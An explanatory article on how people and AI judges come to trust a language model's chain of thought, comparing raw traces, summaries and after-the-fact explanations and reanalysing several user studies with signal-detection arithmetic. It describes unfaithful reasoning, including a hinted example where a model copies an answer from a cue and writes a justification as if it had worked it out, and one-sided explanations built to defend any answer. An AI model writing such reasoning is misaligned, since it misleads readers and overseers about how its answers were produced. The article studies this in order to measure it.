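# When people and AI judges trust a model's chain of thought, and when they should

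## What does it mean to trust a chain of thought?

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a large language model writes before or alongside its answer. Large language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, so a model can build each step on the ones it has already written. In 2022, researchers got models to write chains of thought by asking for them in the prompt. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write them without being asked, often at great length. OpenAI gives a range from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. According to *Thinking Mode*, a developer guide from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, the purpose is "to improve the accuracy of the final response".

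People now also read the chain to decide whether to believe the answer, and developers pass it to other models for the same purpose. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI companies encourage this by marketing visible reasoning as a form of transparency. But a chain can read well and still be wrong, and a reader who trusts it then believes something false for reasons that look good.

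### What the reader actually sees

The "reasoning" a user sees may be any of three kinds of text. A raw trace is a reasoning model's full, unedited chain of thought, including false starts. A reasoning summary is a shortened rewrite of the raw trace. An after-the-fact explanation is a justification a model writes once the answer is fixed, for instance when a user asks a chatbot why it gave that answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) make the same distinction in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* and note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users summaries instead of raw traces.

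The companies' developer documentation confirms this for current models, many of which now show even less. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought of Claude Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5. Developers can request a summary written by a different model; on the newer models, they otherwise get an empty field. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of its models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and sends a summary only on request. Google returns only the final answer by default, and the "thought summaries" described in its *Gemini thinking* are condensed versions of the model's raw thoughts. Google's guides list models only up to Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Google Cloud's *Thinking* extends the summaries to "Gemini 2.5 and newer models", which should include Gemini 4. DeepSeek is the exception, since its V4 models return the chain-of-thought text alongside the answer.

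These rules apply to the APIs developers use to build products, and a chat app may handle the same material differently. Fernandes and colleagues note that ChatGPT, for example, typically puts its reasoning in a drop-down that users can open.

A reader would have trouble telling the three kinds apart by their style. Google Cloud's sample thought summary, in which Gemini solves a quadratic equation, reads like someone thinking aloud ("My gut tells me to try factoring"). In Anthropic's sample, Claude is asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 and works out the answer, 21, in its thinking. Claude then begins its reply by saying it will use the Euclidean algorithm, and goes through the steps as if it had not already found the answer. With the summary switched off, the reply is the only "working" the user sees, and it is much closer to an after-the-fact explanation than to a trace.

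This also limits what researchers can study, because they can only show readers raw traces from models that expose them. Palod and colleagues used traces from DeepSeek R1, and Fernandes and colleagues used traces from gpt-oss-20b, a small model whose weights OpenAI has published. Most evidence about raw traces therefore comes from models other than the ones most people use.

### Models as readers

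An LLM judge is a language model that a developer asks to rate or accept another model's answer or reasoning. The developer supplies the question, the answer, instructions about what to look for and sometimes the chain of thought. The judge returns a score, a verdict of right or wrong, or a choice between two candidates. Many developers ask for open-ended evaluation, but Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave their judge a narrower task. GPT-5.2 screened passages of reasoning for three listed kinds of error, and two people then checked the passages it had cleared. Park and colleagues stress that confirming whether a known error is present is far more constrained than open-ended evaluation.

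A judge's main advantages over human raters are cost and speed. Palod and colleagues paid each participant $3 to $5 to assess eight answers in about twenty minutes. That is manageable for a study, but a developer comparing versions of a model or sifting training examples may want hundreds of thousands of assessments by the next morning, and few people are qualified to assess answers in advanced mathematics or medicine. A judge also works from the same written instructions every time. These advantages don't make its ratings correct, because a model trained on human writing could easily have picked up a human tendency to favor well-written prose.

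### Four things "good reasoning" can mean

Suppose a shop sells an $80 shirt at 25% off and then adds 10% sales tax. The customer owes $66. Here are four chains of thought a model might write about this problem.

- **The sound chain.** 25% of $80 is $20, which brings the price down to $60. Tax is 10% of $60, or $6. The total is $66.
- **The fluent wrong chain.** The shirt is 25% off, and the 10% tax gives some of that back, so the overall saving is 15%. 15% of $80 is $12. The total is $68.
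- **The lucky chain.** 25% of $80 is $22, which brings the price down to $58. Tax is 10% of $80, or $8. The total is $66.
- **The hinted chain.** The customer has mentioned in the question that a friend makes it $66. The model takes its answer from that remark, then writes out the sound chain word for word.

The easiest of the four properties to state is whether the answer is correct, which here means a total of $66. Of the four chains, only the fluent wrong one gives a different total.

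A chain of thought is valid if its steps are true and follow from one another. (Logicians use the word more narrowly, for whether a conclusion follows from its premises, even if the premises are false.) The fluent wrong chain is invalid because it treats percentages of different amounts as if they were of the same amount. The tax is charged on the reduced price of $60, and $6 is only 7.5% of the original $80, so the overall saving is 17.5%, not 15%. The lucky chain is invalid because it makes the discount $2 too big and then, by taxing the full price, makes the tax $2 too big as well. The two mistakes cancel, so a marker who looked only at the final line would give it full credit.

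A chain of thought is plausible if its steps look right to the reader, so plausibility depends partly on who is reading. Anyone who has worked as a cashier will probably spot the error in the fluent wrong chain at once. To many other people the chain will look fine, because its final calculation (15% of $80 is $12) is correct, and perhaps even cleverer than the sound chain, because it uses only one subtraction. Fluency, which is how smoothly and coherently a text reads regardless of whether it is true, can add to plausibility, but a clumsy, halting derivation may still convince someone who knows the subject.

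A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the model's answer. The hinted chain is correct, valid and plausible, but it is unfaithful. If the friend had said $70, the model would have answered $70 and written steps to support it. Rereading the chain would not reveal this, because its words are the same as in the sound chain. Fernandes and colleagues cite several studies in which models' written reasoning diverged from the computation behind their answers. This can happen even though the chain comes before the answer, because the answer depends on everything in front of the model, including the friend's remark, and the chain need not mention all of it.

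| Chain | Correct answer? | Valid? | Plausible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model did reach $66 this way |
| Fluent wrong | No | No | To many readers | Possibly |
| Lucky | Yes | No | To a hurried reader | Possibly |
| Hinted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The "possibly" entries are there because a faithful chain can still contain bad reasoning. A model may really have arrived at $68 by subtracting one percentage from the other, and the fluent wrong chain would then be an accurate record of a bad calculation. A careful reader could use that record to find where the calculation went wrong.

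Not all researchers use "faithfulness" this way. Park and colleagues say it typically refers to whether a chain reliably supports the model's output. The hinted chain does very well by that definition, because its steps lead straight to $66, but it fails completely if faithfulness means showing what produced the answer. A high faithfulness score therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

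### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a reader's stated or felt willingness to depend on the reasoning. Reliance is what the reader does, such as accepting the answer or acting on it. This distinction goes back to research on how people work with automated machinery. Park and colleagues summarise Lee and See's 2004 account of trust in automation as a causal chain from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour.

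Suppose a customer reads the fluent wrong chain and believes that the percentages are right. She comes to feel that the assistant is dependable about prices, intends to pay $68, and pays it. These steps don't always occur together. She might feel entirely confident and still check the receipt out of habit. The man behind her might say in a survey that he distrusts chatbots, then pay whatever the assistant says because he is in a hurry. Park and colleagues conclude that reported trust is a poor stand-in for behaviour, so a study that only asks people how much they trust a model may miss what they would do with its answer.

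Researchers can only assess an LLM judge's trust through its behaviour. A judge can output "I am confident in this reasoning", but that statement is also behaviour, and it is an open question whether anything inside the model corresponds to felt trust. Researchers can count which answers the judge accepts without settling that question.

Calibrated trust is high when the answer or reasoning is sound and low when it is not, which is different from trusting a lot or a little overall. A customer who rejects every chain of thought avoids the incorrect $68 but also rejects the correct $66. A customer who accepts every chain from a model that is nearly always right will rarely be misled, but only because the model is reliable, and will still accept its answer when it is wrong.

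The phrase "answer or reasoning" covers two different standards. Palod and colleagues define appropriate trust as trusting correct answers and distrusting incorrect ones. Park and colleagues focus on the reasoning and expect readers to detect and discount a flawed chain. The two standards agree on the sound chain and the fluent wrong chain, but not on the lucky chain, which reaches the correct answer of $66 despite two errors. A customer who accepts that answer meets the first standard but fails the second, because she missed the errors and trusted a chain that did not deserve it.

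Which standard is right depends, I think one has to say, on what the reader wants from the text.

Someone who is just paying for this shirt needs only the correct total, but someone who wants to reuse the method needs valid steps. The lucky chain taxes the full price. Doing that for a $120 jacket gives $102 even if the discount is calculated correctly, while the correct total is $99.

### When the reader cannot check

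A reader who can verify an answer, from knowledge or with a tool, does not depend on the chain of thought and may ignore it. For example, nobody needs one to work out the price of a shirt, because the sum takes a few seconds. Palod and colleagues build their argument on this point. Readers depend on the explanation when they cannot check the answer themselves, and these are the questions people tend to ask a model, such as whether two medicines are safe together or what a clause in a lease commits them to.

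Such readers differ in how much they know about the subject. Palod and colleagues write that every explanation is equally opaque to someone with no background in it. Other readers know enough to follow the steps but not enough to test them. Their example is a high-school graduate reading a solution to a problem from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The graduate knows the terms, and each line seems to lead to the next, but a false line may look no different from a true one. Park and colleagues point out a further difficulty with moral questions. There is often no agreed answer to check against, and readers' intuitions incline them to approve of any reasoning that reaches a conclusion they already hold.

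Of the four properties, such a reader can judge only plausibility with any confidence. The reader can't determine the correct answer, can at best spot-check validity, and can't reliably tell from the text how the model arrived at its answer. The reader's trust can therefore be calibrated only to the extent that plausible-looking chains are in fact right.

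## How is trust in reasoning measured?

To tell whether trust is calibrated, researchers need to know what the reader felt or did and whether the answer or the reasoning was sound. They usually settle the soundness in advance, by choosing questions with known answers or by inserting errors into the reasoning. The reader's response is harder to measure. Researchers have collected ratings, snap verdicts, decisions about the answer, guesses at where an error lies, and intentions to check. The same reader can look trusting on one measure and wary on another.

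### Rating scales

The most direct method is to ask people. Park and colleagues asked "Would you trust the system to make similar judgments?" on a seven-point scale. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed reasoning in six formats to 50 people and asked, on a five-point scale, how far they would rely on it when making a decision. A reader who liked one explanation from a model she generally distrusts would answer these questions differently, because the first is about the system's future judgments and the second is about the text on the screen.

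*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on explainable AI (XAI), argues that rating scales measure trust better than behavioral measures do, because trust is an attitude. But an average rating doesn't show whether the trust was deserved. If half the chains are sound, readers who give 7 out of 7 to sound chains and 3 to unsound ones have the same mean, 5, as readers who give 5 to everything, but only the first group trusted the sound chains more.

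Researchers have to compare ratings of sound and unsound material. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's scores for teaching videos, including some scores that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts' mean agreement was 3.85 for the correct scores and 2.73 for the wrong ones. The AUC (area under the curve) was 0.77. AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong score gets a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

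### Verdicts on the reasoning and on the answer

A cruder measure is a quick yes or no. *DecepChain* (2025) gives raters 20 seconds to mark the reasoning alone as Trust or Don't Trust, and a clear, sensible path to a wrong number still counts as Trust. This captures a first impression, which is useful because many people skim, but it measures only plausibility. Nobody can check a long derivation in 20 seconds, and a rater who trusts the fluent wrong chain about the $80 shirt has followed the instructions correctly, so researchers can't count that verdict as a mistake.

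Researchers can score people's decisions to accept or reject an answer. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each AI answer was correct, then compared their responses with the answer key. This comes closer to measuring reliance, although saying that an answer is correct isn't the same as acting on it.

Many researchers add a step and ask people to answer the question themselves before seeing the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI advice and found this two-step procedure in 20 of them. Its purpose is to separate being persuaded from having agreed all along. Researchers can then calculate two rates from the disagreements:

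- Relative AI reliance: when the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, how often does she switch to the AI's answer?
- Relative self-reliance: when the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, how often does she keep her own answer?

Both rates can be calculated only for readers who give a first answer, and the readers who depend most on a chain of thought often can't give one. Palod and colleagues asked for a first answer only from participants who said they knew the answer immediately.

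### Finding the error and checking the work

Researchers can test whether people read the steps by planting an error and seeing who finds it. Park and colleagues asked readers, "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?" They describe this as a test of the light scrutiny people ordinarily give a text, and they do not take a "no" to mean that the reader went through every sentence. However, asking the question may make readers more careful than usual.

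A reader who suspects everything will detect every planted error, so researchers also need the false-alarm rate, which is how often readers report an error in reasoning that contains none. Lim and colleagues also asked participants which step was wrong, with "No error" and "I cannot determine" among the options. The chains of thought averaged just under four steps, so a reader who picked a step at random would find the error about a quarter of the time. Participants who chose a step then had to identify the type of error from a list that included three decoys.

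Error-finding tests whether readers notice invalid steps, not whether they judge the answer correctly, since a flawed chain can still reach the right answer by luck.

The remaining measure is willingness to verify. Lim and colleagues asked "Would you verify this reasoning before using it?", with 1 meaning "definitely verify" and 5 meaning "would not verify". A high score is easy to misread because it means *less* checking. The item also measures only the intention to check, which takes no effort to form.

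An experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) counted the actual checks a model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, made when reviewing financial statements that another AI had drafted. The prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost. Checking a whole draft took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it saved time on average whenever the chance of an error was above 27 in 600, or 4.5%. The model checked more when the researchers told it that errors were more common. The experiment provides no evidence about people, but by the same calculation, they too can sensibly skip the check if errors are rare enough and do little enough harm.

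### Why ratings and behavior come apart

Trust ratings can differ from reliance partly because a rating may mostly reflect whether the reader liked the conclusion. In Park and colleagues' data, trust ratings correlated at 0.82 with agreement with the model's verdict. Obstacles can also keep people from using the source they trust most. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because of the social barriers to asking a person. Raees and Papangelis also point out that someone with no better source may have to use a system she doubts.

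People's ratings can also track whether the AI is right more closely than their behavior does. The experts in *EduPanel* said they agreed clearly less with planted errors than with correct AI scores, but they revised their own scores about as often after seeing a planted error (21% of 312 cases) as after seeing a correct AI score (17% of 960).

A single rating at the end of a session can't show whether trust on one question affected behavior on the next. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested this by collecting a trust rating after every problem and comparing it with whether the person accepted the AI's next recommendation.

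### The arithmetic of acceptance

Once readers have accepted or rejected a set of answers, four rates follow from simple counts:

- Recall = right answers accepted ÷ all right answers
- Wrong-answer acceptance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers
- Precision = right answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted
- False trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

False trust is 1 minus precision. It is easy to confuse with wrong-answer acceptance, which has the same numerator but a different denominator. (Palod and colleagues call wrong-answer acceptance "misjudgment".)

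Suppose a hypothetical reader accepts 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. If she reads 100 answers from a model that is right half the time, she accepts 40 of the 50 right answers and 30 of the 50 wrong ones. Of the 70 answers she accepts, 30 are wrong, so her false trust is 43%. If the model is instead right 90% of the time, she accepts 72 of the 90 right answers and 6 of the 10 wrong ones, and her false trust is 6 out of 78, or 8%.

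She hasn't become a better reader. In general, if the model is right a share *a* of the time, and the reader accepts a share *R* of right answers and *W* of wrong ones,

false trust = (1 − *a*)*W* ÷ [*aR* + (1 − *a*)*W*]

so the result depends on the model as much as on the reader. False trust answers a practical question, namely how much of what she now believes is false. But it is only fair to compare false trust between studies in which the AI was equally accurate. Where the AI is right half the time, a reader who accepts everything has a false trust of 50%, which makes 43% look a good deal less impressive.

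Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, offers a way to describe the reader separately from the model. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for people overseeing AI. Suppose every answer leaves the reader with some degree of conviction. Right answers produce more of it on average, but the two groups overlap, like two bell curves of the same width. The reader accepts whatever passes her personal threshold. Her discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centers of the curves, measured in standard deviations. Her bias, *c*, says where she has put the threshold:

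d′ = z(acceptance of right answers) − z(acceptance of wrong answers)

*c* = −½ × [z(acceptance of right answers) + z(acceptance of wrong answers)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(80%) is 0.84. The invented reader's d′ is therefore 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59. A d′ of 0 would mean that she could not tell right answers from wrong ones. Her *c* is −0.55, which is negative because she leans toward accepting.

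A more cautious reader, who accepts only 40% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, has the same d′ of 0.59 but a *c* of +0.55.

| | Trusting reader, AI 50% right | Trusting reader, AI 90% right | Cautious reader, AI 50% right | Cautious reader, AI 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Wrong-answer acceptance | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 57% | 92% | 67% | 95% |
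| False trust | 43% | 8% | 33% | 5% |
| Judgments that are correct | 60% | 76% | 60% | 44% |
| d′ | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The cautious reader has lower false trust with both models, but only because he accepts fewer answers, both right and wrong. He is no better at telling them apart. With the better model he misjudges more than half of the answers, because he rejects 54 of the 90 that are right. The trusting reader judges 76% of that model's answers correctly, but someone who accepted them all unread would judge 90% correctly. The best level of caution depends on how good the AI is, as *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) shows for advice-taking in general. It also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

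Studies differ in which cases they use to calculate d′. Berger and colleagues used only cases in which the person had first disagreed with the AI, because accepting advice one already agrees with doesn't show an ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Their d′ is therefore not comparable with one calculated from all answers.

Small samples cause a different problem because they can produce rates of 0% or 100%, where z is infinite. Palod and colleagues showed each person four right answers and four wrong ones. The trusting reader would accept all four right answers about 41% of the time (0.8 multiplied by itself four times), which would make her d′ infinite. Researchers can adjust the extreme rates slightly or pool everyone's answers, but a pooled figure may hide a few skilled people among many who are guessing. For that reason, *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals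 from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could spot AI teammates, also calculated d′ for each person.

### Scoring an LLM judge

A judge's verdicts can go through the same formulas, but researchers in this area use their own names. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had ten models judge answers with and without the reasoning behind them. They report four rates:

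- Pass rate: the share of answers the judge accepts
- Alignment: the share of verdicts that agree with the truth
- Overconfidence: wrong answers that the judge accepts
- Conservativeness: right answers that the judge rejects

Neither of the first two measures means much unless the reader knows how many answers were correct. On a set of school arithmetic problems where 94% of the answers were correct, a judge that accepted everything would score 94% for alignment.

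The other two need care with the denominator. Tu and colleagues define overconfidence as a share of the incorrect answers, but their figures are shares of *all* answers, since alignment, overconfidence and conservativeness add up to 100%. On the arithmetic problems, one small judge that saw the reasoning had an overconfidence of 5.2%. Only 6% of the answers were wrong, so the judge had accepted about 87% of the wrong answers.

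Tu and colleagues isolate the effect of the reasoning by counting "accept" as 1 and "reject" as 0, then subtracting the verdict without the reasoning from the verdict with it. The difference is +1 if the reasoning changed the verdict from "reject" to "accept", −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if the verdict stayed the same. The average difference is the change in pass rate, so opposite changes cancel out. If the reasoning leads a judge to accept ten wrong answers and to reject ten others that it had wrongly accepted, the average is zero. Tu and colleagues therefore also sort the changed verdicts by whether the answer was right.

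Studies should measure the false-alarm rate of AI judges that look for errors, just as they should for people. Park and colleagues got a judge to catch 90% of omissions with a prompt aimed at missing steps, but it also reported errors in half of the clean chains.

### Agreement between raters

When there is no answer key, as with the quality of an argument, researchers often check whether two raters agree. Raw agreement flatters them. If each rater accepts 80% of chains at random, they will both accept 64% and both reject 4%, and so agree on 68% without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

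κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two raters agree on 84% of chains, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, which means their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect.

Researchers use kappa to measure agreement between two people or between a person and a model. Park and colleagues found a kappa of 0.87 between two annotators who checked the study's clean chains. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) compared an LLM judge with experts on 120 responses. Kappa was 0.87 for factual correctness and 0.83 for logical consistency, but only 0.62 for how well organized the reasoning was. The researchers had chosen the judge from three candidates for its agreement with human raters, which may have raised these figures slightly. A high kappa also doesn't guarantee that the ratings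 are correct, because two raters can agree when the same fluent error misleads them both.

### How the design of a study shapes its result

When researchers plant errors in a chain, they know each error's location and type, and can compare the same chain with and without it. But planted errors are less realistic. Park and colleagues acknowledge that real chains contain subtler and more mixed errors than theirs. The detection rate also depends on how large an error the researcher plants. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of planted errors that were two points off the correct score, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off.

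Palod and colleagues instead used natural errors, which were wrong answers that DeepSeek R1 had given. These errors are realistic, but the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder, so right and wrong answers may differ in ways unrelated to the reasoning shown.

The choice of problems also affects what a study measures. Lim and colleagues kept only the 27 of 140 candidate problems that their model solved correctly in all six formats. These were presumably the easier ones, so readers may not have needed the reasoning to judge them. Palod and colleagues chose exam problems to avoid this, and had people rate their familiarity with each problem so that the answers could be analyzed separately by familiarity. They still could not rule out that some participants knew the material or looked it up.

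They also deliberately made the AI wrong half the time. With a nearly perfect AI, false trust would be rare under every type of explanation, and differences between the types would be hard to detect. But the models people use are often right far more than half the time, and readers may behave differently with those. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) draws on research on human inspectors, who miss a disproportionate share of targets when the targets are rare. If readers of AI reasoning do the same, the example of the invented reader was too simple, because she would probably accept a larger share of wrong answers as the model improved. If that share rose from 60% to 80%, her false trust with the better model would be 10% instead of 8%, which is still low, but she would be catching only one wrong answer in five.

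Time limits have a similar effect. Berger and colleagues note that people are more likely to default to an AI's suggestion under time pressure, especially when they know the AI outperforms them. Palod and colleagues' participants had roughly two and a half minutes per problem, more than seven times as long as a 20-second snap verdict, so acceptance rates from the two procedures aren't comparable.

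Paying participants for accuracy gives them a reason to read, but the incentive can be very small. Palod and colleagues paid $0.25 for each correct judgment on eight problems. Someone who accepted everything would earn a $1.00 bonus, and the trusting reader, at 60% correct, could expect $1.20. If the model were right 90% of the time, the same scheme would reward not reading, because accepting everything would earn about $1.80 and the trusting reader could expect $1.52. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) discusses paying for accuracy only when the AI is wrong, to discourage blind reliance, but that would pay the most to someone who rejects everything. Bonuses also don't reliably improve performance, according to the research reviewed in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025).

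Finally, researchers must decide how much each person sees. Park and colleagues gave each of their 800 participants a single chain so that no one's reaction to one error could affect their reaction to the next, but one response isn't enough to measure how well an individual tells sound chains from flawed ones. Lim and colleagues showed everyone all six formats in random order. This cancels out differences between people, but readers may start comparing formats in a way they never would in ordinary use. Palod and colleagues showed each person one type of explanation, with 25 people per type. Each person made four of the judgments behind a wrong-answer acceptance rate, so each rate rests on about 100 judgments that weren't all independent. Even with 100 independent judgments, a rate near 50% would be uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

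## Does seeing the reasoning help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Showing people a model's reasoning tends to make them trust the model more, but it is less clear whether the reasoning helps them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The three main experiments on this question reached different results, partly because they showed people different kinds of text.

### Exam problems that readers could not check

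Palod and colleagues came closest to testing a reader who depends on the reasoning. Their participants, high-school graduates, judged DeepSeek R1's answers to hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Along with each answer, a participant saw one of the following:

- nothing else
- R1's raw trace
- a summary of the trace in under 250 words, written by a different model, GPT-4o-mini
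- a one-sided explanation, which a third model, DeepSeek V3, wrote after being told to explain why the answer was correct, whether or not it was
- a two-sided explanation, in which V3 gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not

One problem, which asks for the value of an integral, shows how these texts differ. R1 chose the correct answer, π²/4 − 2. Its raw trace includes a shortcut, a doubt about whether it is always valid, a derivation that settles the doubt, and a final check against the options. The one-sided explanation gives much the same mathematics as a tidy proof. The two-sided explanation adds a paragraph of objections. Because R1 had made no mistake, these describe mistakes someone could have made, such as treating an even function as odd. A reader who can't do the integral has to decide whether any of them apply.

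The table shows the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that each group accepted. The d′ values are calculated from those shares using the formula in the previous section.

| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
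| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that raw traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is right. They say that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

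Palod and colleagues' figures suggest that raw traces helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers who saw the trace accepted about 15 more of every 100 right answers than readers who saw only the answer, and they accepted no more of the wrong ones. Palod and colleagues also write that traces and after-the-fact explanations increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but the answer-only group had the highest false trust. They acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that those participants knew too little to judge a bare answer. That may well be true, but it implies that the other groups got some help from what they read.

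The conclusion fits the one-sided explanation a little better. Readers who saw that explanation accepted more wrong answers than any other group, although their acceptance of right answers rose by more than their acceptance of wrong ones.

There is still a reasonable case for preferring the two-sided explanation. Readers who saw it judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as readers who saw the raw trace. The groups differed mostly in caution, with nearly the same d′ but a lower threshold for accepting answers in the trace group (a *c* of −0.39, against −0.19). Someone deciding whether to take two medicines together should probably prefer the two-sided explanation, because its readers accepted 47% of wrong answers, compared with 54% for the trace, even though they also rejected more right ones.

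With so few judgments per group, these differences are all uncertain. (The percentages for the answer-only and two-sided groups fit 96 judgments instead of 100, so one participant's data may be missing from each.) Even if all the judgments were independent, the rise in d′ from 0.16 to 0.57 would have a standard error of about 0.26, so the result is compatible with no improvement or with one twice as large. The 7-point fall in wrong-answer acceptance with the two-sided explanation is only about one standard error. Of the eight differences from the answer-only group, only two reach two standard errors. Both are increases in the acceptance of right answers, one with the raw trace and the other with the one-sided explanation. With eight comparisons, one difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

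The choice of problems adds to the uncertainty. Four of each participant's eight problems were the same for everyone, and R1 had got two of those four wrong. Half the evidence about wrong answers in each group therefore comes from just two traces. If one of them contained an obvious mistake, raw traces would seem more informative than they generally are.

### Who benefited from the reasoning

Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew the answer immediately, might solve the problem with more time, or could not solve it. The table gives the share of correct judgments, followed by false trust.

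| Familiarity | Answer only | Raw trace | Summary | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer | 80.0% / 29.2% | 63.6% / 33.3% | 79.2% / 21.4% | 76.9% / 33.3% | 61.5% / 28.6% |
| Might solve it | 47.4% / 51.0% | 61.7% / 41.3% | 51.8% / 44.9% | 61.0% / 37.3% | 64.0% / 35.7% |
| Could not solve it | 46.7% / 54.3% | 58.9% / 43.9% | 57.0% / 48.1% | 51.2% / 53.6% | 56.7% / 45.9% |

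People who thought they knew the answer did best with no explanation, as you would expect if they were only comparing R1's answer with their own. Everyone else did slightly worse than chance when they saw only the answer, and better with any of the four texts.

Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided explanations for people who are unsure they can solve a problem. The figures support this for people who thought they might solve it. Among those who said they could not, the raw trace did best on both measures. This group matters most here because they are least able to check, but the difference between the two texts is about two percentage points and probably means nothing. The figures for people who knew the answer are even less reliable. Percentages like 61.5% and 76.9% correspond to 8 and 10 out of 13, so some of those cells may contain very few judgments.

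Participants also said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the raw traces. This order is almost the reverse of how much the texts could show about how R1 reached its answer. The raw trace was the only text R1 produced on the way to its answer, and V3 wrote the one-sided explanations without seeing R1's reasoning.

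The published percentages are detailed enough to reconstruct the number of judgments behind them. For the raw trace they come out as follows:

| Reader's view of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful (113 judgments) | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Not helpful (87 judgments) | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

The overall 54% acceptance rate for wrong answers is an average of two very different rates. When readers felt the trace had helped them, they accepted nearly every answer, including 84% of the wrong ones. They rejected most wrong answers when they felt it hadn't helped, but also almost half of the right ones. Their judgments were correct more often when they felt the trace hadn't helped (66.7%) than when they felt it had (55.8%). With the two-sided explanation, they were correct more often when they felt helped (64.0%) than when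 they didn't (50.9%).

Participants rated how helpful the reasoning was after judging the answer, so the ratings don't show that feeling helped makes people careless. Someone who has just rejected an answer is unlikely to say that the reasoning behind it was helpful. The trace may have failed to convince them, or they may have disliked the answer and marked down the trace because of it.

### Solving logic problems alongside an AI

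Fernandes and colleagues ran a much larger experiment and preregistered it, publishing their predictions before collecting the data. Their 559 participants answered ten logical reasoning questions in the style of the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), with an AI chat window beside the questions. They had to consult the AI at least once per question and could ask it anything. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI answered five of the ten correctly, which means a participant who always copied it would score 5.

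| | Answer only | Raw trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 183 | 189 |
| Model | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-5 |
| Score out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' estimate of their score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

Neither kind of reasoning raised scores, though Fernandes and colleagues had predicted that both would. The summary group scored about the same as the answer-only group but trusted the AI more. Both groups used GPT-5, so this is the study's cleanest comparison, and it suggests that the summary increased trust but not accuracy. The sessions also took longer, averaging 59 minutes against 43, although some of that time went on extra rating questions.

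The raw-trace group scored significantly lower than both other groups. The reason is unclear, because this group differed in two other ways. One was that it used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b instead of GPT-5. The researchers matched the two models' scores on the ten questions, but couldn't match their writing styles or the kinds of mistakes they made. Participants could also ask follow-up questions, which the smaller model may have answered less well.

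The other difference was that the AI's answer stayed hidden behind a button until the trace had finished. Fernandes and colleagues hid it to make people think first, and they argue that the trace did harm even though this should have encouraged careful reading. They may be right, but a long trace may also be harder to follow when the reader doesn't know where it is heading. The researchers accept that the result applies to open models with long traces, and say that a better test would use the same model for every group.

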